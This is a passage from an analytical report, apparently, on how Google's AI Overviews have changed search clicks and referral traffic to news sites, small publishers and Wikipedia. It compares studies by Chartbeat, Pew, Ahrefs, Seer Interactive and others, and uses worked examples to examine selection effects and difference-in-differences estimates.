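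The statement also covered only the year to August 2025, before much of the fall that Chartbeat measured. Search Engine Journal's *Zero Click Searches At An All-Time High* reports that by June 2026 only 40% of US searches led to a click on the open web, a record low in data from the research firms Datos and SparkToro. This doesn't prove that total clicks fell, because people may have searched often enough to make up the difference.

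In July 2026, Nick Fox, the Google executive above Reid, wrote that AI features alone were sending websites "billions of clicks" every week, and that Search as a whole was still sending billions a day. Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* pointed out that neither number came with a baseline or a method. If "billions" can mean anything from two to nine, AI features could supply anywhere from about 3% of Search's clicks (two billion a week out of nine billion a day) to 64% (nine billion a week out of two billion a day). The clicks from AI features are also not necessarily extra, because some of those searchers would have clicked an ordinary link if Google had shown no AI answer.

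Google also disputed the Chartbeat figures in the Reuters Institute's report, saying they left out clicks from Google News, according to Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*, a summary of a PCMag article. The figures did leave out those clicks, but including them probably wouldn't change the result. Referrals from Google News to breaking news stories fell 7% at Define's top brands, and an earlier Chartbeat series showed the service in steady decline.

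That earlier series, from August 2025, is the best outside support Google has had for its claim that clicks were stable, and Search Engine Roundtable called it the first study to back up that claim. But the 19% of traffic it credited to search included Discover, which had by then become the main source of Google referrals, according to Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search*. Google Search must therefore have supplied less than half of the 19%, and growth in Discover could have hidden the decline in Search.

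When Google added click data for its AI features to Search Console in December 2026, it claimed that half of the sites that appear daily in those features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. It also claimed that nearly a third of clicks from the features go to sites the user had not visited from Search in the past year. In the first claim, every site counts equally, regardless of size. An early check of ten sites found an average click-through rate of 2.7% in AI features and 7.1% in ordinary web search, according to International Business Times Australia's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Most of the sites examined by Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, also had lower rates in the AI features, though Wilson-Beales cautioned that they were not a fair sample of the web.

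The new reports cannot show how many clicks a site would have had without AI answers. They also combine AI Overviews with AI Mode and leave out individual searches. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Search Links Without New Click Data* reports that a Google representative said there was "no data to share" when asked in May 2025 for evidence that clicks from AI-enhanced search were more valuable. Google has still not published how many organic clicks it sends in total for any year, or a breakdown by country or type of site. A yearly total for news sites alone would settle much of the argument.

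### Which differences have an explanation

The choice of period could explain much of the gap between Graphite's figure for newspapers and Chartbeat's figure for its network. Graphite found an 11% fall by comparing all of 2025 with all of 2024, while Chartbeat compared one December with the next. Suppose a site gets 100 clicks a month throughout 2024 and the first half of 2025, and that number then falls steadily to 66 in December. Its December clicks are down 34% from a year earlier, but its total for 2025 is down only 10%.

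Differences in the sample explain a good deal more. Graphite's 40,000 sites include many that are not publishers. Publishers that rely on recipes and product reviews lost more than newspapers that many readers search for by name. Carly Steven, the Daily Mail's head of search, told Tobitt that most of the paper's search traffic came from people who had typed its name, and that AI Overviews had therefore done little harm to its total traffic.

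Neither explanation reconciles Define's figures with Chartbeat's for the United States. Define's clients lost 16% of their search clicks in spring 2024 and never recovered. Chartbeat's US sites were getting about 26% more traffic from Google Search in November 2024 than in May 2023. Each click from Google should produce about one page view that Chartbeat credits to Google, so the difference between counting clicks and counting page views does not explain the gap. Define's clients may publish more evergreen content, but neither company has released enough detail to check.

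The counts also differ on whether the decline is speeding up. Press Gazette's figures imply that search visits to the ten biggest US news sites fell about 18% in the year to July 2025 and 16% in the following year. For the next ten sites, the falls were about 35% and 17%. But across Chartbeat's network, the annual fall nearly doubled from the first year to the second. Smaller sites may have caused the acceleration, but Chartbeat has not published the second year's figures by site size.

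The largest unexplained difference concerns traffic from everywhere else. At Press Gazette's 50 sites, visits from all sources fell 37% in two years, nearly as much as visits from search, and search's average share of traffic only slipped from 32% to 30%. In Chartbeat's network, page views from Google Search fell by about 53% over the same period while the total fell by only about 14%. Part of the reason could be that Chartbeat's total includes internal traffic, which grew from 37.9% to 40.4% of page views, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*. Without it, the total that remains is:

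> 0.86 × 59.6 ÷ 62.1 ≈ 0.83

That is still a fall of 17%, less than half of what Press Gazette found. If Press Gazette's figures are right for the biggest American news sites, those sites have lost readers from almost every source of traffic, and a change to Google's results page can explain only part of the loss.

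## Why smaller sites lost more

The biggest American news sites lost many readers, but in Chartbeat's network smaller sites lost a larger share of their search traffic. Chartbeat divided its clients into three groups by size:

| Group | Average page views a day | Change in search referrals |
|---|---|---:|
| Small | 1,000 to 10,000 | −60% |
| Medium | 10,000 to 100,000 | −47% |
| Large | Over 100,000 | −22% |

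Axios gave these as changes over two years. The 60% is for the small group as a whole, so some of its sites will have lost more, and the two Russian reports were wrong to say "up to 60%". 9to5Google's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* wrongly presented all three figures as falls in traffic from Google alone. The table leaves out sites with fewer than 1,000 page views a day, including many personal blogs.

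### Why the total follows the large sites

Chartbeat's 4,000 or so sites had about 7.2 billion page views a week, which is roughly 1.03 billion a day, or 250,000 per site. The average is far above the threshold for a large site because a few very big sites pull it up. Even if all 4,000 sites had 100,000 page views a day, the most a medium site can have, they would produce only 39% of the total, so large sites must supply at least around 60%. If 2,000 small sites had 5,000 page views a day each, they would supply only about 1%.

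It then seems odd that large sites lost only 22% of their search referrals over two years, when the whole network lost 34% of its page views from Google Search in one. The main reason is Google Discover, which the size figures include and the 34% does not. According to the advertising news site PPC Land, Chartbeat's chart put Google Search at 5.8% of page views in early February 2026 and Discover at 14.9%. Undoing the one-year falls of 34% and 16% gives a rough figure for the two together:

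> a year earlier = (5.8 ÷ 0.66) + (14.9 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 26.5
>
> latest level = 5.8 + 14.9 = 20.7
>
> combined fall = 1 − (20.7 ÷ 26.5) ≈ 22%

The network's combined traffic from Search and Discover fell about 22% in one year, the same as the figure for large sites. Large sites supply most of the traffic, so the two figures should be close if the figures by site size also cover one year, as the "YoY" label on Chartbeat's chart indicates.

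A two-year period is harder to reconcile with earlier Chartbeat data. Across 3,750 Chartbeat sites, the combined share of traffic from Search and Discover rose from 36.8% in November 2023 to 40.6% in November 2024, according to Digiday's *Referral traffic from Google Discover increases in 2024 amid the steady decline*. If the amount of traffic from the two also grew by about a tenth, it would have fallen only about 14% over the two years, less than any of the three groups lost. But a share can rise without any growth in traffic, so these figures don't rule out a two-year period. Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026) repeated the two-year period in July, and Chartbeat has not publicly resolved the conflict.

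If the period was two years, the high search traffic in late 2024 would also help explain why the figures differ. The 34% fall is measured from that high point, while a two-year comparison would start before it.

### Sites that change groups

The way Chartbeat grouped its sites could exaggerate the effect of size. It grouped them by "Daily Average Pageviews" but has not disclosed which dates the average covers. If it used each site's traffic at the end of the period, a medium site that lost most of its readers would count as a small one, and its loss would inflate the small group's figure.

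Six hypothetical sites each get two thirds of their page views from search. Three start in the medium group and three in the small group. In each group, one site loses 10% of its search traffic, one loses 20% and one loses 90%. Their other traffic stays the same.

| Site | All page views a day, start | From search, start | From search, end | All page views a day, end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 12,000 | 8,000 | 7,200 | 11,200 |
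| B | 12,000 | 8,000 | 6,400 | 10,400 |
| C | 12,000 | 8,000 | 800 | 4,800 |
| D | 6,000 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 5,600 |
| E | 6,000 | 4,000 | 3,200 | 5,200 |
| F | 6,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 2,400 |

The medium and small groups both lose 40% of their search traffic when sites are grouped by their size at the start. If they are grouped by their size at the end instead, site C counts as small. The medium group's search traffic then falls from 16,000 to 13,600, or 15%, while the small group's falls from 20,000 to 8,000, or 60%. This gap comes entirely from how the sites are grouped. Grouping them by their average size over the whole period might not remove it, because if C shrinks steadily, it averages 8,400 page views and still counts as small.

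Most real sites would be less likely to change groups. A site that got a quarter of its page views from search and lost them all would drop out of the medium group only if it started below about 13,300 page views a day, or below a somewhat higher number if the lost visitors used to open several pages each. A site that falls below 1,000 page views leaves the table, which makes the small group's loss look smaller.

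But a few very large losses could still distort the result. *The Internet's Most-Read Tech Publications Have Lost 58% of Their Google Traffic* (Halevi, 2026) tracked ten technology sites using estimates from the search-data company Ahrefs. US visits from Google to one of them, Digital Trends, fell 97%, from 8.5 million in March 2024 to 265,000 in January 2026. That is a fall from about 275,000 visits a day to 8,500, so by that measure alone it would have gone from a large site to a small one.

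If Chartbeat adds up the traffic in each group, one site like Digital Trends would initially count as much as 137 small sites with 2,000 search visits a day each. It is unknown whether Digital Trends was in Chartbeat's data. Chartbeat could settle the matter by grouping sites by size at the start.

### Explanations for the gap

Chartbeat and Axios both suggest that well-known names and direct relationships with readers protected the large publishers. But direct relationships can't explain much of the gap in search referrals, because regular readers, newsletters and apps make a site less dependent on Google without increasing the visits it gets from search. A site that falls from 10,000 search visits to 4,000 has lost 60% of them whether it has 500 direct readers or 500,000.

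Readers also use Google to reach publishers they already know, by typing in the name and clicking through, and these visits count as search traffic. An AI summary is a poor substitute for the site they want, as the Daily Mail's experience suggests. Large publishers probably get more of these searches, but Chartbeat has published no figures for them by publisher size. Being well known may not protect publishers for long, though. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that direct visits and searches for publishers' names have been falling for some time, and that AI is not the root cause.

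The evidence that big sites have a larger share of regular readers dates from 2014. That year, the analytics firm Parse.ly found that 16% of visitors to news sites with over 10 million monthly visitors came back within 30 days, compared with 9% at sites with under a million, according to Poynter (2014). Parse.ly had expected niche sites to have higher return rates.

A shortage of staff is also a weak explanation for the larger losses. Search Engine Journal's *Search Referral Traffic Down 60% For Small Publishers, Data Shows* points out that small publishers have the fewest resources to build other sources of traffic, but this mostly explains why they struggle to replace lost search visitors. Having fewer staff could make later losses worse, because a site that publishes less gives Google fewer new pages to show. Digital Trends laid off almost all its full-time staff in early 2025, according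 to 9to5Google. In January of that year, its search traffic was already down 69% from its peak, at 2.6 million monthly visits, and by May it had fallen to 0.6 million. The layoffs may have caused some of the later fall.

There is much better evidence that the type of content matters. Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews were about seven times as common on searches phrased as questions as on other searches, which exposes guides and explainers most. PPC Land cites data from Index Exchange, an advertising marketplace, on the ad requests that 1,200 publishers' pages send when they load. Those requests fell 7% in a year for news, but 40% to 50% for health and careers.

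Content also seems to matter among sites that all started large. In Halevi's data, How-To Geek, which mostly publishes step-by-step guides, lost 85% of its search traffic, while Mashable, which covers more entertainment, lost 30%. That difference is too large to dismiss, even though Halevi exaggerated the losses by measuring each fall from the site's best month, and editors at several of the sites questioned the estimates.

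There is no evidence that Chartbeat's small clients publish more evergreen content than its large ones. Chartbeat's network is mostly news and media, so many of the small sites could be local newspapers. The company already sorts sites into categories such as "health" and "home and garden" when it reports visits from chatbots. Comparing small and large sites within a category would show how much of the gap remains.

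The mix of Search and Discover could also explain some of the difference, since Discover traffic fell less. PPC Land says Discover favours publishers that produce a lot of content, which would help large ones. But at the network's average rates of decline, even a site that got all its Google traffic from Search would have lost far less than 60% of it in 2025.

### Changes to Google's ranking

Small sites may also have lost more when Google changed its ranking. *Google AI search shift leaves website makers feeling ‘betrayed’* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star, draws on interviews with 25 publishers and people who work with them. Some interviewees said Google had moved traffic from independent sites to big media brands and forums such as Reddit. Google replied that people looking for first-hand experience often want forums and videos as well as blogs. Lily Ray, a search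 specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, suggested that good small sites could suffer by accident because they can look similar to the AI-generated spam that Google is trying to remove.

Google launched AI Overviews to the general public in May 2024, too late to have caused several of these losses. In October 2024 Google invited about 20 site owners to its headquarters. One of them, Mike Hardaker, told Google's chief search scientist that most of the group had struggled with little or no traffic for more than a year, so their trouble began at least seven months before the launch. The owner of Charleston Crafted, a home-improvement site, suspected AI answers, but the site had already lost over 70% of its Google traffic by about April 2024.

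These cases make ranking changes a plausible cause of small sites' losses over two years. But if Chartbeat's figures by site size cover only 2025, the early losses came before that period, and ranking changes could explain the 60% loss only if they came later.

Bloomberg also asked Similarweb to examine 67 small sites about fashion and lifestyle, travel, home improvement, and cooking. Traffic fell in all four categories, most steeply in travel. The sample included no large sites, so it can't show whether small ones did worse. The data firm BrightEdge told Bloomberg that the sites getting the most visits from AI Overviews were mainly big ones such as TripAdvisor and Wikipedia. Big sites also get many clicks from ordinary results, so this doesn't show that the overviews favour them.

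### Individual sites

Reporters tend to write about sites with extreme losses, so their stories can't show what a typical site lost or whether small sites lost more than large ones. Site owners also can't know how many visitors they would have had without AI Overviews. Details in the stories can still help test an explanation for the losses.

The Planet D, a travel blog run by a Toronto couple, got 90% of its traffic from Google Search. According to The Star, its traffic fell by half in the first few months after AI Overviews launched in 2024. The couple stopped updating the blog when traffic was down 90% and revenue almost as much. The timing fits their view that AI Overviews were to blame, but the fall seems too large for that to be the only cause. If traffic from other sources had held steady, a 90% fall would mean the blog had lost all its search traffic, but AI Overviews appear on only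 some searches, and some people who see them still click. *How Google and AI are Killing Travel Blogs Like Mine*, from the travel blog Dangerous Business, reports that the site lost about 40% of its traffic in 2024.

Digital Trends' decline also started early. Its estimated search traffic fell 27% between March and April 2024, before the launch of AI Overviews, and then halved between August and October. Abrupt falls like these look more like the result of ranking changes than of the gradual spread of a new feature.

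Stereogum, a music site, lost 70% of its advertising revenue in 2025. In *Getting Killed By AI*, its founder blamed Google's AI search, but the same post describes record traffic every year since 2020. Stereogum has a very small staff, but it probably isn't small by Chartbeat's definition. It says millions of readers visit directly each month, and even two million readers opening one page each would produce over 65,000 page views a day. It also had a newsletter and paid subscriptions, much as Chartbeat recommends to small publishers, but they did not prevent the loss.

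Raptive, a media company that represents 5,700 online creators, can compare many more sites than any single owner can. In 2025 it estimated that sites would eventually lose 25% of their traffic to AI Overviews, and said the effect on its clients had been smaller so far. The forecast covers traffic from all sources. Even a site that gets half its visitors from search would lose 50% of its search traffic under this forecast, less than the 60% that Chartbeat's small publishers had already lost.

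## Clicks on searches with and without an AI Overview

Several researchers have tried to isolate the effect of AI Overviews by comparing clicks on searches with and without one. The effect on publishers' total traffic also depends on how often overviews appear. Tobitt reports Graphite's estimate, from Similarweb data, that overviews cut click-through rates by around 35% and appear on about 30% of searches. If both kinds of search would otherwise produce the same number of clicks per search, overviews would remove about 10.5% of all clicks (0.35 × 0.30). If overviews appeared on 60% of searches, they would remove 21%.

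### How often AI Overviews appear

Published estimates of the share of searches that show an AI Overview range from 12% to 67%, mostly because researchers count different searches. Xu and colleagues used searches that were trending on Google. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) sampled 12,000 queries from nine collections of real searches, including questions put to Google and shopping queries from Amazon. The Daily Mail tracks search terms that matter to its own site, excluding searches for its name.

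Two other studies recorded whatever ordinary people searched for. One is by the Pew Research Center, an American nonprofit. The other, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), is an experiment with desktop users. Its latest figure for how often searches trigger an AI Overview comes from a June revision, which PPC Land described.

| Source | Searches counted | Period | Trigger rate |
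|---|---|---|---:|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending US searches | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending US searches phrased as questions | March–April 2026 | 64.7% |
| Pew Research Center | Searches by a panel of US adults | March 2025 | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Searches by US desktop users | January–February 2026 | about 41% |
| Aral and colleagues | Sampled queries, run in the US | 2025 | 67% |
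| Daily Mail, in Tobitt | Its tracked terms, on mobile | Early 2026 | 12% (UK), 19% (US) |

Trending searches are mostly about events. Sports made up 51% of the sample that Xu and colleagues collected, and only 9.8% of the sports searches produced an overview. Questions made up less than 8% of the sample, but 64.7% of them produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches. At those rates, if half of the searches had been questions, the overall rate would have been 37%, close to the 41% for ordinary desktop searches.

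The 67% comes from a set of queries that probably includes a larger share of questions than people's usual searches. In the seven countries that already had overviews in 2024, Aral and colleagues got an overview for 74% of questions in 2025 but only 15% of navigational searches, which people make to reach a particular site. The set is more useful for measuring change, because they ran identical queries in both years. The US rate rose from 42% to 67%, so Google must have started showing overviews on more of the same searches.

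The Daily Mail's rate is low because searches for breaking news rarely trigger an overview, though searches about celebrities, such as "Ed Sheeran wife", often do. The paper's head of search told Tobitt that the rate had levelled off below its mid-2024 level. This is consistent with the rise in the sampled queries if Google added overviews mainly to subjects that the Daily Mail doesn't track.

Even within one subject, the share of searches that show an AI Overview depends heavily on which queries are chosen. BrightEdge found overviews on 88% of the healthcare queries it tracked in December 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Surges Across 9 Industries*. Among trending health searches, the rate was 26.6%. Trending searches are more likely to concern something in the news, while tracked ones may be about symptoms people look up every day.

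Pew found overviews on 18% of searches, and the experiment found them on 41%. This gap is harder to explain by the type of search, since both sets of searches came from ordinary use. They were collected ten months apart, while Google was expanding overviews. The people in the experiment may also have typed longer searches. In Pew's data, overviews appeared on 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more.

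### Pew's comparison

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the best-known study of clicks, used records from 900 US adults who had agreed to install an app that logs the pages they visit. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches. Pew ran each search again between 7 and 17 April to see whether it produced an overview, then checked which page the person had opened next.

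People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source in the overview on another 1%. Some links appear both in the overview and in the ordinary results, and Pew counted clicks on those as clicks on the overview. Comparing about 9% with 15% is therefore fairer, and makes the click rate 40% lower on pages with an overview, instead of 47% lower. People also closed or left their browser on 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

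Google told Search Engine Journal that Pew's study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" (*Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*). Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* pointed out that Google did not say what the flaws were. The complaint about the queries looks weak, because they were the panel's own searches rather than ones Pew chose. The polling company Ipsos had recruited the panel by sampling home addresses, so that it would resemble the adult population. People who let a company log their browsing may still search differently from everyone else.

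Duane Forrester, who used to work on Microsoft's search engine Bing, raised a different objection, telling Search Engine Journal that the sample is a minute fraction of the roughly 500 billion searches Google handles each month. But a sample's precision depends on its own size and hardly at all on the fraction it covers. The number of people matters more here than the number of searches, since one person's searches tend to resemble each other. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis by the Pew team, accounted for this resemblance and still found a gap about 13 times its standard error, which is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

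The delay between the searches and the re-runs is a more serious problem. Google changes which searches get an overview, so Pew must have put some searches in the wrong group. If those mistakes were random, they made the two groups more alike, and the true gap is larger than Pew measured.

The delay could also have caused Pew to miss clicks. If someone clicked a link in March that had dropped off the first page by April, Pew would have recorded that person as leaving Google for an unrelated site. This may be one reason Pew found only about 14 clicks per 100 searches overall, while SparkToro found 23 clicks to the open web per 100 US searches in early 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Sends 23% Of Queries To The Open Web*. Results for news change fastest and rarely include an overview, so most of the missing clicks were probably in the group without overviews, which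 would also make Pew's gap between the two groups too small.

Pew's Aaron Smith defended the study to the BBC, saying its findings were "broadly consistent" with those of web analytics firms, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*. Agreement between studies is weaker evidence if they share a flaw, and most of these compare searches that differ in more than whether an overview appears.

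### The selection problem

Google tends to show AI Overviews on searches that an overview can answer. Many of those are simple factual questions, which led to few clicks even before AI Overviews. Because of this selection effect, searches with overviews would get fewer clicks than other searches even if the overviews changed nobody's behaviour.

Suppose people make 10,000 searches. They click a result in 6% of simple factual searches and 16% of all others, whether or not they see an overview. Google shows overviews on two thirds of the factual searches and about 5% of the others.

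| | Searches | Click rate | Searches with a click |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **With an overview** | **2,000** | **8%** | **160** |
| Simple factual | 1,600 | 6% | 96 |
| Other | 400 | 16% | 64 |
| **Without an overview** | **8,000** | **15%** | **1,200** |
| Simple factual | 800 | 6% | 48 |
| Other | 7,200 | 16% | 1,152 |

The totals match Pew's 8% and 15%, even though the overviews in this example have no effect on clicks. A researcher who could sort the searches by kind would find the same click rate with and without an overview within each kind.

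Chapekis and colleagues at Pew used a statistical model that adjusted for each person's general tendency to click, the length of the search, whether it began with a question word, and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. After these adjustments, the odds of a click were still about half as high with an overview as without one (e^−0.68 ≈ 0.51). Halving the odds would turn a 15% click rate into about 8%, so the adjustment barely changed the gap. The gap was narrower for longer searches. For a search ten words longer, the odds with an overview were about 61% of the odds without one.

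This makes it unlikely that the wording of searches explains Pew's result. But wording is only a rough guide to what people want. "How old is the king" and "how do I fix a leaking radiator" are both questions, and the second is much more likely to send someone to a website. The researchers say their data cannot establish cause.

Google's new click reports show that click-through rates vary widely with the purpose of a search. Lily Ray of Amsive looked at more than 30 sites and found that links to giveaways and sweepstakes in AI features often had rates of 13% to 21%. The rate was close to zero for pages of quotations and captions, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*. All of these links appeared in AI features, so the presence of an AI answer can't explain the difference.

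Comparing click-through rates for the same article removes differences between pages, though the searches that lead to it can still vary. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* compares them for three of the site's own news stories. The rates were 4.4%, 2.8% and 3.3% in AI features, against 4.8%, 3.5% and 7.6% in Search overall. All three stories had lower rates in AI features, but three are far too few to estimate a typical effect.

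### Following the same searches over time

Another way to reduce the selection problem is to measure the same searches before and after overviews arrived. Ahrefs, a company that sells data and software to search marketers, has done this twice. The later study, *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026), selected 150,000 search terms that showed an overview in December 2025 and 150,000 terms used by people looking for information that did not show one. It used Search Console data for the average desktop click-through rate of the top result.

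| Search terms | December 2023 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overview in December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% | −78% |
| No overview | 7.6% | 3.9% | −49% |

Law assumed that without overviews, the first group would have fallen by the same proportion as the second. Using the unrounded rates:

> expected rate = 7.26% × (3.89 ÷ 7.57) ≈ 3.73%
>
> actual rate = 1.57%, which is 58% lower

This is a form of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group exposed to something with the change in a similar unexposed group. The two groups here had almost equal click-through rates in 2023, when neither had overviews, so an initial difference in how often people clicked can't explain the later gap.

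The 49% fall on terms without overviews makes the 58% estimate less certain. Law suggests that other features on the results page caused that fall. If the cause, whatever it was, had a larger effect on terms with overviews, the 58% is too high.

The article also misinterprets its own calculation when it says that Google now "keeps" 58 of every 100 clicks that a top page used to earn. For every 100 clicks in 2023, about 51 would have remained in 2025 without overviews, but only 22 did. On these figures, overviews accounted for about 30 of the lost clicks and other changes for 49. The 58% also applies only to the top result. The estimated loss was smaller further down the page, falling to 19% at the tenth position.

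Ahrefs' first study, published in April 2025, found a loss of 34.5% between March 2024 and March 2025. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are quietly draining clicks from top sites* reports that the top result's click-through rate on terms with overviews fell from 7.3% to 2.6% over that period. The increase to 58% in the second study may mean that people had become more willing to rely on the overviews, but part of it could come from a different mix of terms. Each study selected terms that had an overview when the study ended, and Google had extended overviews to more searches by the second study.

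### Seer Interactive's clients

Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, published the often-quoted 61% fall in click-through rate in November 2025. It tracked 3,119 informational search terms for 42 of its clients from June 2024 to September 2025. On terms that had an overview at the end of that period, the rate fell from 1.76% to 0.61%, which is a fall of 65%, not 61%.

The click-through rate for terms without an overview also fell, from 2.74% to 1.62%. If the rate for terms with an overview had fallen in proportion, it would have ended at about 1.04%. The actual rate was 41% below that, a much smaller drop than the headline figure.

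Seer Interactive found that the terms with overviews already had a click-through rate 36% lower than the others in June 2024, and concluded that Google tends to put overviews on searches that never drew many clicks. This is probably partly right, but AI Overviews had launched in the United States the month before, so some of those terms may already have been losing clicks to them. Ahrefs' figures for December 2023 predate the launch, and they show an initial gap of only 4% when both groups consist of informational searches.

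Seer Interactive's larger follow-up, *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), covers 5.47 million queries for 53 brands. In January 2025, the searches it classed as having overviews had a higher click-through rate than the others, 3.19% against 2.75%. Selection can evidently skew the comparison in either direction, depending on whose searches a study includes. By December, the rate had fallen to 1.31% for searches with overviews and risen to 3.16% for those without. By February 2026, the rates were 2.36% and 3.82%. Applying Law's calculation to these rates gives a loss of 64% in December and 47% in February.

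The estimate changed so much in two months that it is a poor guide to a stable effect. A few clients also influence it heavily. One account supplied 47% of the cases in which an informational search showed an overview that didn't cite the client. Seer Interactive also found that click-through rate can fall sharply without any loss of clicks. Between September and October 2025, clicks on informational searches where an overview cited the client stayed at about 400,000, but the rate fell from 2.52% to 1.21% because Google showed those clients' links more than twice as often.

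The follow-up offers some support for Google's claim that a link in an overview is valuable. For every million times they appeared in informational searches, clients got about 20,700 clicks when an overview cited them, 9,400 when an overview didn't cite them, and 33,500 when there was no overview. But Seer Interactive warns that well-known brands are more likely both to be cited and to attract clicks, so the citations themselves may not explain the difference between cited and uncited clients.

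### How large the selection effect is

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by comparing places with and without overviews, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did with different language editions of Wikipedia, or by hiding overviews from randomly chosen people. Hiding overviews also lets researchers check for selection, because they can measure how often the affected searches lead to clicks when no overview appears. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, those searches produced 0.61 organic clicks each without an overview, compared with 0.66 for searches that would not have shown one anyway. That difference of about 8% is far too small to explain a gap like Pew's, unless Pew's panel used Google very differently from the experiment's participants.

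## Natural experiments: Wikipedia and Reddit

The uneven launch of AI Overviews created a *natural experiment*, in which an outside event exposes one group to something but not a similar group, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used it to study visits to Wikipedia and found a decrease. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, used a different gap in Google's coverage to study discussion on Reddit and found an increase.

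### The same article in different languages

AI Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024, but reached Germany only in March 2025 and France in July 2026. Wikipedia publishes monthly counts of search engine visits to each article in each language. About 40% of the English edition's traffic came from the United States, according to Search Engine Journal, while most readers of the German and French editions lived in countries without AI Overviews.

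Google delayed the French launch for reasons unrelated to Wikipedia. Journal du Net's *Google va déployer ses fonctionnalités d'intelligence artificielle AI Mode et AI Overviews* (2026) explains that Google had promised the French competition authority that its negotiations over payments to the press would not affect how it presented publishers' content. A €250 million fine in March 2024 for breaking such commitments made Google more cautious. If Google had delayed because French people were losing interest in search, the French edition of Wikipedia would be a poor guide to what would have happened in English.

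Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use difference-in-differences, the method that Law applied to search terms. Suppose an article about volcanoes gets 1,000 search visits a month in English and 200 in German. After the launch, it gets 850 in English and 180 in German. The German article lost 10%, so without AI Overviews the English one should have fallen to 900. It fell to 850, so the estimated effect is a loss of 50 visits, about 5.6% of 900. This estimate is valid only if both versions would otherwise have changed by the same percentage, an assumption economists call *parallel trends*.

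Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared search visits to English Wikipedia articles with search visits to their German versions (499,927 articles) and French versions (530,873 articles). Between December 2023–April 2024 and May–December 2024, search visits to the English articles fell 5.45% relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, are about 3% to 8% for German and 2% to 7% for French.

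The average of the two results implies a loss of about 100 million visits a month, out of roughly 1.95 billion that the matched English articles would otherwise have received. Wikipedia withholds very small counts, so the researchers filled some gaps in the post-launch data with assumed values. Changing those values moved the estimates by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### What the estimate implies for American readers

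A 5% fall across all readers of English Wikipedia understates the effect on those who had AI Overviews. If only the 40% of traffic from the United States was exposed, the whole loss must have come from that part:

> French comparison: 4.82% ÷ 0.40 ≈ 12%
>
> German comparison: 5.45% ÷ 0.40 ≈ 14%

This rough scaling assumes that Americans made up the same share of search visits as of all traffic, and that only they saw AI Overviews. The second assumption is wrong for part of the period, because Google began extending the feature to Britain, India and many other countries in August 2024. If, on average, 50% of the traffic was exposed over the eight months, the effect on exposed readers would be about 10% to 11%.

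Even in the United States, most searches showed no overview, so the effect on a search that did show one must have been larger still. How much larger depends on the share of searches leading to Wikipedia that showed an overview, which nobody has measured for 2024. If that share was 42%, as Aral and colleagues found for their sampled US queries that year, a 12% to 14% loss would mean about 30% fewer visits from searches with an overview. If it was 18%, as Pew found for ordinary searches in March 2025, the loss would be around 70%. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes a randomised experiment that found a fall in clicks of about 40%, within that wide range.

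### The Japanese check

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also compared 315,054 English articles with their Japanese versions, stopping in July 2024 because Japan got AI Overviews in August. The average monthly search visits per article show where the result comes from:

| Edition | December–April | May–July | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 5,836 | 4,947 | −15.2% |
| Japanese | 926 | 941 | +1.5% |

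English articles kept 84.8% of their visits, while Japanese articles reached 101.5% of theirs. The ratio of the two is 0.835, so visits to English articles fell 16.5% relative to visits to Japanese articles.

That is three times the main estimate, for a period when fewer countries had AI Overviews. The researchers treat it only as support for the direction of the effect, which seems right. School calendars could explain part of the difference. American universities mostly finish in May and schools by June, while Japanese schools stay open until late July, so students' searches in English would drop earlier than those in Japanese.

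The German and French comparisons have a milder version of the same problem. They run through December, so they include the autumn term, but they still compare winter and spring with the rest of the year. One year of data can't show whether English visits usually fall more than German or French ones after spring. Repeating the calculation for 2022 and 2023 would help test this.

### Why the first estimate was 15%

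The first version of the study, published in February 2026, estimated the loss at about 15%. The researchers replaced that figure in late August, and the October version keeps the new one. They have not explicitly said why they changed it, but the numbers in their May version suggest a good reason.

That version used daily page views from all sources and compared 52,262 English articles with the same articles in four other languages, spoken mainly in countries that did not yet have AI Overviews. The new measure counts only arrivals from search engines, which AI Overviews should affect directly.

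The larger problem was how the researchers subtracted one change from the other. These are the average daily views per article before and after 22 March 2024, when Google began testing AI Overviews on some ordinary US searches:

| Edition | Before | After | Change in views | Change in per cent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −17% |
| Japanese | 262 | 239 | −23 | −9% |
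| Portuguese | 102 | 92 | −10 | −10% |
| Hindi | 117 | 72 | −45 | −38% |
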